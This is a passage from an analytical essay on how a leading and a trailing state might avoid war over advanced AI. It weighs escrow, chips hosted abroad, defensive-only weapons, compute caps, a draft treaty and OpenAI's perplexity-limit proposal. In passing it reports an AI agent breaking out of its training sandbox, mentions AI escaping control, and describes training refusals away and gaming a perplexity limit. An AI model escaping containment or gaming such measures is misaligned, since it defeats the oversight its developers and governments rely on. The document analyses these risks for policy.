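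The leader would keep the economic growth and the time for safety work that its lead makes possible, and give up only the option of crushing its rivals. Patell and Guest think this restraint would serve the United States' own interests, because a war with a near-equal would do it great harm even if it won. They note that at points during the Cold War, Washington designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

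The trailing state could also gain. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* (2025) that other states could live with a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee not to trample them and to share the resulting wealth. Such a guarantee would be hard to trust. States that break treaties usually lose trade and military partners, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not need them. Its intentions could also change if new leaders took office or the old ones came to enjoy their new power.

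The leader can reassure a rival more easily if the rival is unsure that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. Suppose subjugation would be four times as bad for the trailing state as a war now. That state does better to wait as long as it puts the chance of subjugation below 25%. Several weak measures together might lower its estimate from 35% to 20%, although they would not convince a government that was certain it would be subjugated. Influential people in China appear more sceptical of the current language-model approach to AI than their American counterparts, according to Delaney's review of deterrence. The leader's promise of restraint also may not have to last for ever, since rivals may expect to catch up.

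Limits on use cover only what the leader's government chooses to do with its AI. Delaney points out that a superintelligence that escaped American control would be as bad for China as one that helped Washington dominate it. So a trailing state that fears an accident needs safety rules in addition to these limits.

The word also has a broader meaning in American foreign policy. In *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use it for a policy of avoiding foreign wars and entangling alliances and concentrating on the economy. They do not consider China's pursuit of AI an existential threat, and they think a gap between the two countries matters only if it grows large enough to endanger the American homeland. A United States with fewer quarrels abroad would have fewer occasions to use AI against anyone, which might reassure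 Beijing. But the same policy calls for lighter regulation and heavy investment in American AI, so the lead could grow, and a later president could reverse the policy.

### Promises, rules and laws

Diplomacy is not binding, and private assurances are easy to give. But regular talks can help the leader learn whether its assurances are working and whether a rival is considering an attack. They also let the rival hear from each new set of officials. Patell and Guest add that diplomats can draw attention to uses of AI that would benefit both countries, such as eradicating diseases.

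In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a formal pledge between the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He suggests that Washington make the pledge official doctrine and limit its use of new AI capabilities so that nobody sees them as tools of subjugation. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but he sees promises as a base for further steps.

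These promises must be kept at different times. A trailing state that renounces sabotage gives up a threat it might carry out today in exchange for a promise about what the leader will do once it is much stronger, so the trailing state has reason to ask for something firmer than a promise.

The leader could build the promise into its AI. AI developers write model specifications, documents that set out how a system should behave, and train their systems to follow them. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, both in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Patell and Guest suggest writing that principle into the specifications of American AI. A system that followed it would refuse to help subjugate another country. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney calls such a refusal a strong antidote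 to a decisive advantage.

Building refusals of hostile requests into the leader's AI would restrict what its government could do with it, but there are several ways around such limits. Training does not make refusals reliable, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply train them away. The trailing state would have to trust that the model it had examined was the one in use, and that the leader had no other powerful model in secret. Checking for secret models might mean tracking large amounts of computing power inside the leader's territory. A model that refused hostile requests might also help invent a technology that soldiers could use without it, or help build a successor that would not refuse. Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation of AI to pass the limits on to the next, but limits that nobody can remove are dangerous if the developers chose them badly.

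A government can also change suppliers. On 28 February 2026, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off*, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had rejected Pentagon contract terms because, by its account, they did almost nothing to rule out using its model for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. A few hours later, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its own models for the military's classified networks. Although the dispute was not about foreign sovereignty, a Chinese official could reasonably conclude from it that a limit in one company's model does not bind the American government.

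Rules within the government could make the limits harder to drop. Patell and Guest propose that the government audit any removal of the limits, let as few people as possible use unrestricted models, and change the specifications only through a public process. It could also appoint officials with a record of caring about sovereignty. The weapons that would worry rivals most would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's arrangements for its most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can exempt some of these programs from normal reporting, so only a handful of legislators and their staff learn about them. Patell and Guest want the United States to end that exemption for AI-derived weapons and declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. But the declaration might convince rivals that the weapons were coming.

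Congress could make it harder to order a first strike, meaning an attack that aims to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress beforehand. Government lawyers argued that the air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", and that those on Syria in 2018 did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest would require the president at least to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. This requirement would need careful wording to cover AI-run strikes. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-run strike might fall outside that definition because it could last only a few hours and involve no soldiers.

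Covert action has looser rules. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or can delay the notice and report in a "timely fashion", which the law does not define. Patell and Guest suggest a fixed deadline and notice to more committees.

All these laws would bind the president, and the trailing state could read them. But it would never see the secret notices, so it would have to trust American legislators to object. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and Congress might even approve the attack.

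### Putting assets in escrow

Escrow would penalize the leader for breaking its promise. In Patell and Guest's scheme, the United States would deposit money, computing power or other assets with an independent holder, and get them back only if it respected its rivals' sovereignty. The penalty would not depend on American voters, or on other countries' ability to punish a much stronger state. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept this today, and they are not sure it should. They have in mind a future in which the danger of preventive war is far greater.

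The trailing state must trust whoever holds the assets to enforce the penalty against the most powerful country in the world, and the leader must trust the holder not to find a pretext for keeping them.

The right size for the deposit is also hard to judge. In the four-period example, an even split requires a deposit worth more than 1.3. But a leader that attacked might also try to seize its assets back. If it had a 50% chance of succeeding, the deposit would have to exceed 2.6, and at 80% it would have to exceed 6.5, which is more than the two states have to divide in total. The holder could reduce this danger by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, because the leader would then have to surprise both its rival and the holder at the same moment.

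AI might also make the leader too rich to care about losing its deposit, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the leader's economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government determined to dominate others would probably accept losing a few artefacts.

### Housing the leader's chips abroad

Patell and Guest consider computing power a promising deposit. The leader would install many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely to train and run models. Because the chips would remain useful, the leader could leave them there indefinitely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

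Losing money would only punish the leader, but losing chips would also weaken it. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as its rival. If it keeps half of them at home, it will still have five times as many as its rival after a breach, so the threat of losing the other half may not deter it. If it keeps only a tenth at home, a breach will leave it with only as many as its rival. The arrangement therefore has to cover most of the leader's chips, including new ones as it builds them. Even then, the host might act too late, since weapons that AI had already designed might work without the chips.

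*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar institution, the neutral data centre. A third country or an international body would run it, both rivals would inspect the equipment, and nothing would normally go in or out unless both agreed. Its main purpose would be to check compliance with agreements, but it could also hold chips for ordinary AI work. A state with much of its computing power there would lose that power if it left an agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest that states move their chips to neutral territory gradually and at the same pace, so that they can reassure each other.

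The two states would have to decide whether moving chips in lockstep meant moving equal numbers or equal proportions. If they moved equal numbers, a trailing state with a tenth as many chips as the leader would run out while the leader still had nine-tenths of its own at home. Moving equal proportions would put far more of the leader's hardware at risk.

The host can always take the site by force, and it might threaten to do so over an unrelated dispute. Harack and colleagues think a centre that only checked compliance would give its host little or no power. A country that held most of the leader's computing power would be in a much stronger position. Dividing the chips among several hosts would weaken each one's threat, but the leader would have to trust several governments.

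Theft is another danger, because whoever controls a building can more easily copy the models inside it. Harack and colleagues say such centres face security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They expect each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines to protect its secrets from a physical attack. That right would also let the trailing state destroy the leader's deposit without first proving a breach.

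The leader could instead keep its chips at home but have them run only with licences issued abroad. If its rival issued the licences, the leader could not leave the agreement and keep running the chips. But the rival could also withhold licences for its own reasons. Harack and colleagues discuss making both sides vulnerable in this way, or dividing the power to issue licences among several parties.

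### When the window closes

The leader can't use money while it is in escrow, so it will want a return date. But if it knows the date, it can behave well until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest offer a version of escrow that accepts that the protection is temporary. The leader would get its assets back a substantial time after it reached an agreed level of AI. Until then, its rivals would be fairly safe. The states could use the time to negotiate a new international order, or the trailing state could develop its own AI and restore some of the balance.

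The four-period example can show what a temporary promise is worth. Suppose the trailing state remains weak, with a 10% chance of winning a war from the second period on, and the leader takes all it can once it gets its assets back. The trailing state will keep the peace only if it expects more than the 1.9 it could get by fighting at once. The table gives the thresholds that the trailing state's share and the leader's deposit would have to exceed for peace to hold.

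| When the leader gets its assets back | Trailing state's share of each prize until then | Deposit at that share |
|---|---|---|
| After period 4 | 47.5% | 1.23 |
| After period 3 | 63.3% | 1.07 |
| After period 2 | 90% | 0.80 |
| After period 1 | No share is enough | None is enough |

If the window closes after the third period, the trailing state gets nothing in the fourth, so it must collect its 1.9 in the first three. If the window closes after the second, it needs nine-tenths of both prizes. An early return date requires a smaller deposit because the leader will soon be free to take what it wants, but the leader must make much larger concessions first. A promise is worthless if it expires before the leader gains its advantage.

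The concessions could be smaller if the trailing state used the window to catch up. Suppose that by the fourth period it again had an even chance of winning a war. The leader would then have to offer it 0.4 to keep the peace. Together with half of each of the first three prizes, that makes 1.9, so a share slightly larger than half would be enough. However, as its advantage shrank, the leader would gain the motive for preventive war that its rival once had, and the deposit would have to outweigh that motive too.

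Negotiating a new order would also be difficult, because the leader could expect better terms after the window closed and so would gain by stalling. The trailing state might insist that the assets stay in escrow until both sides signed a settlement, but it could then keep them there by rejecting every offer.

The states might also disagree about when the window had opened. A leader that wanted its assets back soon would have reason to claim it had already reached the agreed level of AI, even if the most dangerous capabilities were still to come.

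### Weapons that can only defend

In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler described active shields, which are weapons with built-in limits on attacking. Sensors would collect evidence of what was happening, and software would unlock the weapon only if that evidence showed that someone had attacked its owner. A leader whose powerful weapons all worked this way could not use them to strike first.

Drexler argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that advanced AI could design and build such defences on a huge scale, along with ways of verifying them. To illustrate why rivals might want them, he values mutual security at 95 for each side, and domination at 100 for the winner and −100 for the loser. A bid for domination then makes sense only if the chance of losing is below 2.5%. Mutual security is worth nearly as much as winning because Drexler expects AI to make both sides rich in any case. He acknowledges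 that this may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an enemy. He also expects that distrust, institutional habits and ignorance of the option will hold states back.

The trailing state would have to trust that the weapons were active shields, that nobody could remove the constraints, and that the leader was not building unconstrained replacements. The shields would also have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as limited even after five years of serious effort, because such weapons are mobile and closely guarded.

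The leader would run a risk too, because its defences would stay locked if a rival could hide an attack from the sensors. But the leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons. Patell and Guest point out that each government would have reason to argue for an unlocking rule that it secretly knew how to exploit.

A simpler constraint is to limit where a weapon works. The leader could program a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, to disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. The missile would only have to detect its location, which is much easier than determining who started a war. But it also could not be used to retaliate against that rival, so the leader would want to keep other missiles for deterrence.

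Even a purely defensive weapon can threaten a rival. A perfect missile defence would take away the rival's ability to retaliate, so its owner could blackmail the rival with a small number of ordinary weapons. Active shields would therefore protect the trailing state only if the agreement also limited missile defence or the offensive weapons the leader kept.

### Automatic penalties

Under automatic degradation, the leader's weapons would remain usable, but a first strike would trigger a penalty. Sensors would detect the strike and send the evidence to a mechanism that the leader could not easily control. That mechanism would lock or destroy some of the leader's important assets, possibly AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centres. A partial precedent is the snapback clause in the 2015 Iran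 nuclear deal, which could restore UN sanctions without a new vote to impose them.

Both sides would have to trust the trigger. A false alarm could disable the leader's defences in peacetime, and a rival could try to cause one just before attacking. Forging a properly authenticated message may be hard, but Patell and Guest think fooling radar or seismic sensors could be easier. An override would protect the leader from false alarms, but the leader could also use it to escape a penalty it deserved. A temporary lock would reduce the harm from a mistake but would also be a weaker deterrent.

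*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a similar danger, that AI commitment devices in general can prevent recourse when the stakes are high and enable extortion. A rival that had learned how to trip the switch could demand concessions just by threatening to trip it. Patell and Guest raise the related worry that once the United States had any reliable way to bind itself, others might press it to promise much more than respect for their sovereignty.

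The penalty would also come after the strike. By then the leader might have built replacement systems that lack the trigger, although that would cost money and the agreement could treat it as a breach. If the strike had left no rival able to fight back, the leader could take its time rebuilding.

### Sovereignty guarantees and fading leverage

Each of these measures needs a definition of what the leader must not do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes two such definitions for a sovereignty guarantee. Both could draw on mechanisms from a companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate processor to AI chips.

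Under the first definition, the leader promises not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. This protects nuclear powers and the allies they defend. Some of the forbidden technologies are easy to foresee, such as highly advanced missile defence, which the superpowers restricted by treaty during the Cold War. But AI might also find new ways to stop missiles or destroy them before launch. To rule these out, inspectors might eventually have to monitor the leader's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think such monitoring could be less far-fetched if AI running on the special chips did most of the research, but still very intrusive.

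Under the second definition, the leader promises not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that could threaten others. This would protect states without nuclear weapons and give nuclear states an extra safeguard. For weapons that can both attack and defend, Aarne and Petrie imagine drones whose AI can tell attack from defence and refuses to take part in an offensive. They call this one of their most speculative ideas. The distinction is also not always clear, since a state under attack might bomb missile launchers on enemy soil and call it defence, though it could hardly call conquering the country defensive.

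A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader keep most of the benefits of its AI, while a balance-of-power guarantee would require it to hold back or share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect a leader to strongly prefer a sovereignty guarantee. The trailing state has reason to prefer a balance-of-power guarantee. If it accepts a ban on only the dangerous technologies it can foresee, the leader can keep improving its AI in every other way. By the time an unforeseen weapon appears, the trailing state may be far behind in technology and wealth. It can still ask for new terms, and may still have nuclear weapons to back up the request, but it will be in a weaker position.

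The size of this loss depends on how fast power shifts. In the four-period example, the trailing state could expect 1.9 from a war in the first period and only 0.2 from a war in the second. If it accepted a sovereignty guarantee in the first period and discovered a gap in the guarantee in the second, it would have to bargain with about a tenth of its former strength. So it has reason to press for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while the leader still needs its consent.

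The leader could try to make a sovereignty guarantee more attractive by promising that the ban would cover any new weapon that threatened its rivals' deterrents. Somebody would have to decide which inventions counted, and by then the leader might be strong enough to ignore the decision.

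## Limiting how far the leader may go

With a balance-of-power guarantee, the trailing state would not have to trust the leader's promises about how it will use its AI. The most direct way to provide that guarantee is for both states to agree on a limit to what they may build.

Unlike limits on use, a limit on development also covers the danger of AI escaping its makers' control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from that danger in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they want the world to stop short of superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let other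 countries continue, the next contender would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### What an agreement could cap

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to build a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A cap on it prevents the leader from using its larger supply of chips to train a bigger model than its rival can. Training compute is also fairly easy to measure, because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips. But a cap doesn't stop the leader from finding methods that get more capability from the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite research that found that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a run at the cap would produce a model that would take 81 times as much compute to train today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the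 design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

Equal caps on each training run can also leave the two states very unequal. Suppose no run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and the leader owns 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips while the trailing state owns 100,000. Each state uses half its chips to train models and half to run them, with one chip per running copy. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, a training run at the cap would occupy about 11,700 chips for a day.

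| | Trailing state | Leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Largest training run allowed | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Copies running at once | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Maximum-size runs possible in a year | about 1,560 | about 7,800 |

The two states' best models may be equally good on the day they sign, but the leader can run five times as many copies for weapons, intelligence or research, and test five times as many ideas. That probably won't bring five times the progress, because the easy discoveries run out. But suppose the extra testing lets the leader make its methods five times as efficient each year, while the trailing state makes its own three times as efficient. After two years, the leader would get 25 times as much out of each capped run as it does today, and the trailing state nine times as much.

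A cap on total compute would limit the leader directly, but the states would have to agree on the number. Suppose the leader has 500,000 chips and the trailing state has 100,000. A cap of 100,000 each would require the leader to give up four-fifths of its stock, while freezing both stocks would preserve its five-to-one advantage. A cap of 500,000 each would let the trailing state catch up if it could get the chips. The states could also fix a ratio, as the naval powers did for warships in 1922. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Even a perfect count of chips would not cover each side's algorithms or what it was using the chips for.

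Capability limits would apply to what a model can do, however its developer trained it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists abilities that could be limited, such as copying itself without help, doing a large share of today's intellectual work, or carrying out cyberattacks at a set level. Such limits would stop the leader from using better methods to get further ahead, although it could still run more copies of a permitted model. But capabilities are much harder to measure. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a developer might discover only afterwards that it had crossed the limit. Finke adds that no one has yet defined capability levels that would hold up against a developer trying to get around them.

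An agreement could also limit the military forces that AI would improve, instead of AI itself. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted each superpower to two missile-defence sites, and START I in 1991 capped each at 6,000 deployed warheads. A modern equivalent might cap interceptors or autonomous submarines. Such a cap would apply when a state turns a capable AI system into military strength, which Fearon expects to be the slowest step. Inspectors can count launchers and visit factories, but they can't count cyberweapons, and a software update can make a weapon far more dangerous without changing the count. The leader would also keep the better AI and the richer economy, so it could rearm faster if the agreement broke down.

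### The draft by Scher and colleagues

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would cap training compute and control chips and research. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which was below the frontier at the time. DeepSeek had used about three times that much to train its V3 model. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a country would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

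People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025, but developers could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Better methods would gradually make the compute cap ineffective, so the draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to monitor. It makes exceptions for specific uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work.

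Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Members would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory to the data centre. Private owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

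An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Council decisions would need the consent of both, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body under the council. The trailing state would therefore have an equal say over the rules, however far behind it was. But either state could also stop the council from tightening the limits, and if methods kept improving despite the research ban, whichever state was benefiting more would have a reason to do so. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

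The draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Members would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. This is close to the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that the states would have agreed on the limits beforehand and inspectors would monitor compliance. The limits would also apply early, at the stage of chips and training runs, as Abecassis recommended when he criticised that strategy.

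Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Those that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues expect the combined influence of the United States and China to persuade nearly every other country to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors without formally joining, as it already does with nuclear safeguards. The council could add members, but until then, all other participating countries would be accepting rules that the United States and China could change without them.

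Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. But the United States would still have a lead just after signing, because it would keep its existing models and chips, and the draft's rules on registering and producing chips don't limit how many a country may own. If the leader had trained its best model with 10²⁶ FLOP before the agreement, a trailing state limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would need training methods 100 times as efficient to match it. Developing those methods would take about four years at the recent rate of improvement, and the research ban is meant to prevent that improvement.

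### When the limit ends

Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the restrictions once researchers have a record of solving safety problems and agree that their methods work. Finke, in a paper for a July 2026 workshop, looked at how a compute limit of this kind should end. He reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defined success and would end once it was achieved. Instead, they mainly set out how a member may leave.

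START I was to last 15 years, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date but contained a similar clause, which the United States used to withdraw in 2002. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, many members refused to recognise the withdrawal. An escape clause can therefore lead to a dispute over whether a state had the right to use it.

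Finke wants a condition for relaxing the limit to reflect the real level of risk, to be easy to verify, to leave states enough control over their own affairs, and to have some precedent. These aims conflict. It is easy to verify that five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safe. A panel of experts could judge safety better, but governments might not accept its verdict.

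Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state that expected to win a renewed race could therefore reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the limit to lapse. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, disagreement on the council would instead leave the limit in place.

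Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to rival the leading members and is starting to build a data centre to house those chips. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so members would have time to respond before the new one was ready. The notice period would be shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements covered by an earlier study he cites. He would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

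The leader could use the same clause against the trailing state. If it worked at ten times today's pace, it would make more progress in four months than it would in three years at today's pace. The trailing state would have four months' warning but could do little with it without a supply of chips.

The four-period example shows how a temporary limit can lead to war before it ends. Suppose a limit keeps the two states equally strong for two periods, and when it ends the trailing state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.5 to 0.1. In the second period, war is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.4 to the trailing state. Waiting is worth at most 1.1, which is the whole of that period's prize plus a total of 0.1 from the last two periods. The trailing state therefore attacks in the second period, so the limit only delays the war.

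If the limit loosens in stages, so that the chance falls to 0.3 in the third period and 0.1 in the fourth, peace is worth up to 1.5 and the trailing state waits. Finke also envisages raising the limit in a series of gradual steps. But even if the states raise permitted compute gradually, power could still jump suddenly, because developers may spend the years before each increase preparing for it.

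Before agreeing to a temporary limit on the leader, each government will consider who is likely to be ahead when it ends. A leader that expects to keep its advantage will prefer an early end, while the trailing state will want the limit to last until it has caught up. A limit with no end date would reassure the trailing state, but the leader would have to give up its advantage indefinitely, based on what people know about AI today.

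### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In late 2026 the leading American companies began to discuss limits of their own. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that an AI agent broke out of its training sandbox, and that in September the company temporarily stopped work on its strongest models. OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively.

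The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Developers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for using perplexity because most of what AI can do comes from getting better at predicting text. He published OpenAI's own scores even though they would help its competitors. His first limit would hold until researchers had a better way to monitor AI, for example a successor to reading a model's written reasoning, the current practice.

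A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute cap, because a developer that finds a better way to predict text will reach it sooner. But developers split text into units of different sizes, which affects the score. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses more units per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models seem closer to any limit.

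Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, since he too wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He objects mainly that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model learns tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems by trial and error, and perplexity does not measure these gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. A limit on the first stage would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

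OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's objection. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models anyone can download, capability at the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of those models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the most advanced systems, a cap could at best roughly halve the pace of progress.

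Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They also point out that a developer could cheat, for example by making a model that never uses the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity, because it would give no probability to words containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

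Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers could keep discovering better training methods during the limit and apply them all at once when it ends. If methods became three times as efficient each year, efficiency would jump 27-fold at the end of a three-year limit. That would be the kind of sudden shift in power that makes the trailing state attack in the example. A rival could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because it would gain time and developers could add further limits later, but would like it much better if it also restricted the search for new methods.

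OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal also addresses companies, although the balance of power is between countries. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the American companies accepted the cap and their progress slowed by half, China could catch up in about 14 months. The US government would therefore have reason to oppose a strict limit unless Chinese companies accepted it too.

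### Who gives up more

The leader has more to lose from an equal limit. In the four-period example, suppose the two states split the first prize evenly and the trailing state never attacks. Without a limit, the leader can expect 0.5 in the first period and 2.8 over the next three, a total of 3.3. A limit that kept the states equally strong, with an even split throughout, would give it 2, so it would lose 1.3 by signing. If the trailing state would attack without a limit, the leader would get 1.9, so it would gain only 0.1 by signing. On these numbers, the leader should sign only if it thinks an attack is at least 93% likely. A more destructive war would give the leader more reason to sign, but it would also make an attack less likely.

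The danger of losing control of AI may be a better reason to sign. Suppose unlimited development carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and the limit removes it. If catastrophe only meant losing the later prizes, the leader would still expect 2.52 from them without a limit and 1.5 with one. It would prefer the limit if it thought catastrophe would also do harm worse than losing about ten more prizes. A government that believed AI could cause human extinction would presumably think so, but one that dismissed the idea would see little reason to give up its lead.

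The trailing state would gain a great deal from a limit if the leader's advantage would otherwise have grown. But if the trailing state expected to catch up, the limit could keep it in second place. The leader would still have its larger stock of chips and the more powerful models it had already built, and under Scher and colleagues' draft it could veto any loosening of the rules. China would have particular reason to object if it expected to produce a growing share of the world's advanced chips.

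Both governments might therefore refuse the same limit, each expecting to do better without it. The leader could make a freeze more acceptable by giving the trailing state access to its existing models, so that neither side would start with better ones.

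## Sharing access, ownership and control

States could also keep a balance of power by letting AI advance and giving the trailing state a share in it. The leader would keep its AI but give up exclusive use of it. Neither state would have to forgo the medicines and economic growth that better AI would bring, as both would under a cap.

Sharing does less to prevent accidents than to divide power, because an AI system that escapes control is dangerous no matter how many governments own it. It can take forms ranging from a payment to a jointly owned laboratory.

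| Arrangement | What other states receive | What the leader can still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and other benefits | Money, services or computing power | Stop paying |
| Guaranteed access | Use of the leader's models | Build a better model and keep it |
| Shareholding | Profits and some votes in AI companies | Regulate or seize the companies |
| Mutual veto | The power to switch off the leader's chips | Use whatever it has already made with them |
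| Joint project | A say in the most important decisions | Whatever the project's rules allow, unless it breaks away |

### Payments and other benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things a leading state could share: the resources for developing AI (such as chips and data), the use of finished systems, and the money AI earns. Money is the easiest to share because doing so doesn't reveal how the leader's models work.

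AI may also produce so much wealth that even a small share is attractive. Suppose that in the four-period example AI makes each of the last three prizes ten times as large, but only if there is no war. Without a war, the two states have 31 to divide instead of 4. The trailing state still expects 1.9 from fighting at once, so a binding promise of slightly more than 6% of every prize would keep the peace. But if the growth would continue after a war, the winner would collect it, so fighting would be worth 15.4 to the trailing state, and it would again demand nearly half.

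Even when 6% is enough, the commitment problem remains, because the leader could cut its later payments to a total of 0.2 once the trailing state was weak. But escrow is more practical here than in the original example. A leader that had promised 6.5% of each prize would save about 1.75 by breaking that promise, so the deposit would need to be only about 6% of what the leader keeps from the last three prizes.

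Many proposals for benefit sharing are aimed at countries other than the trailing state. Dennis and colleagues focus mainly on low- and middle-income countries, and point out that leading states may share AI to gain partners, enforce export controls or win support for their own safety rules. Officials in the Trump administration have promoted access to American AI to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. This kind of sharing strengthens the leader's side. It can also expose recipients to coercion, because a country that runs its public services on foreign AI has a lot to lose if the supplier cuts it off.

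### Guaranteed access to models

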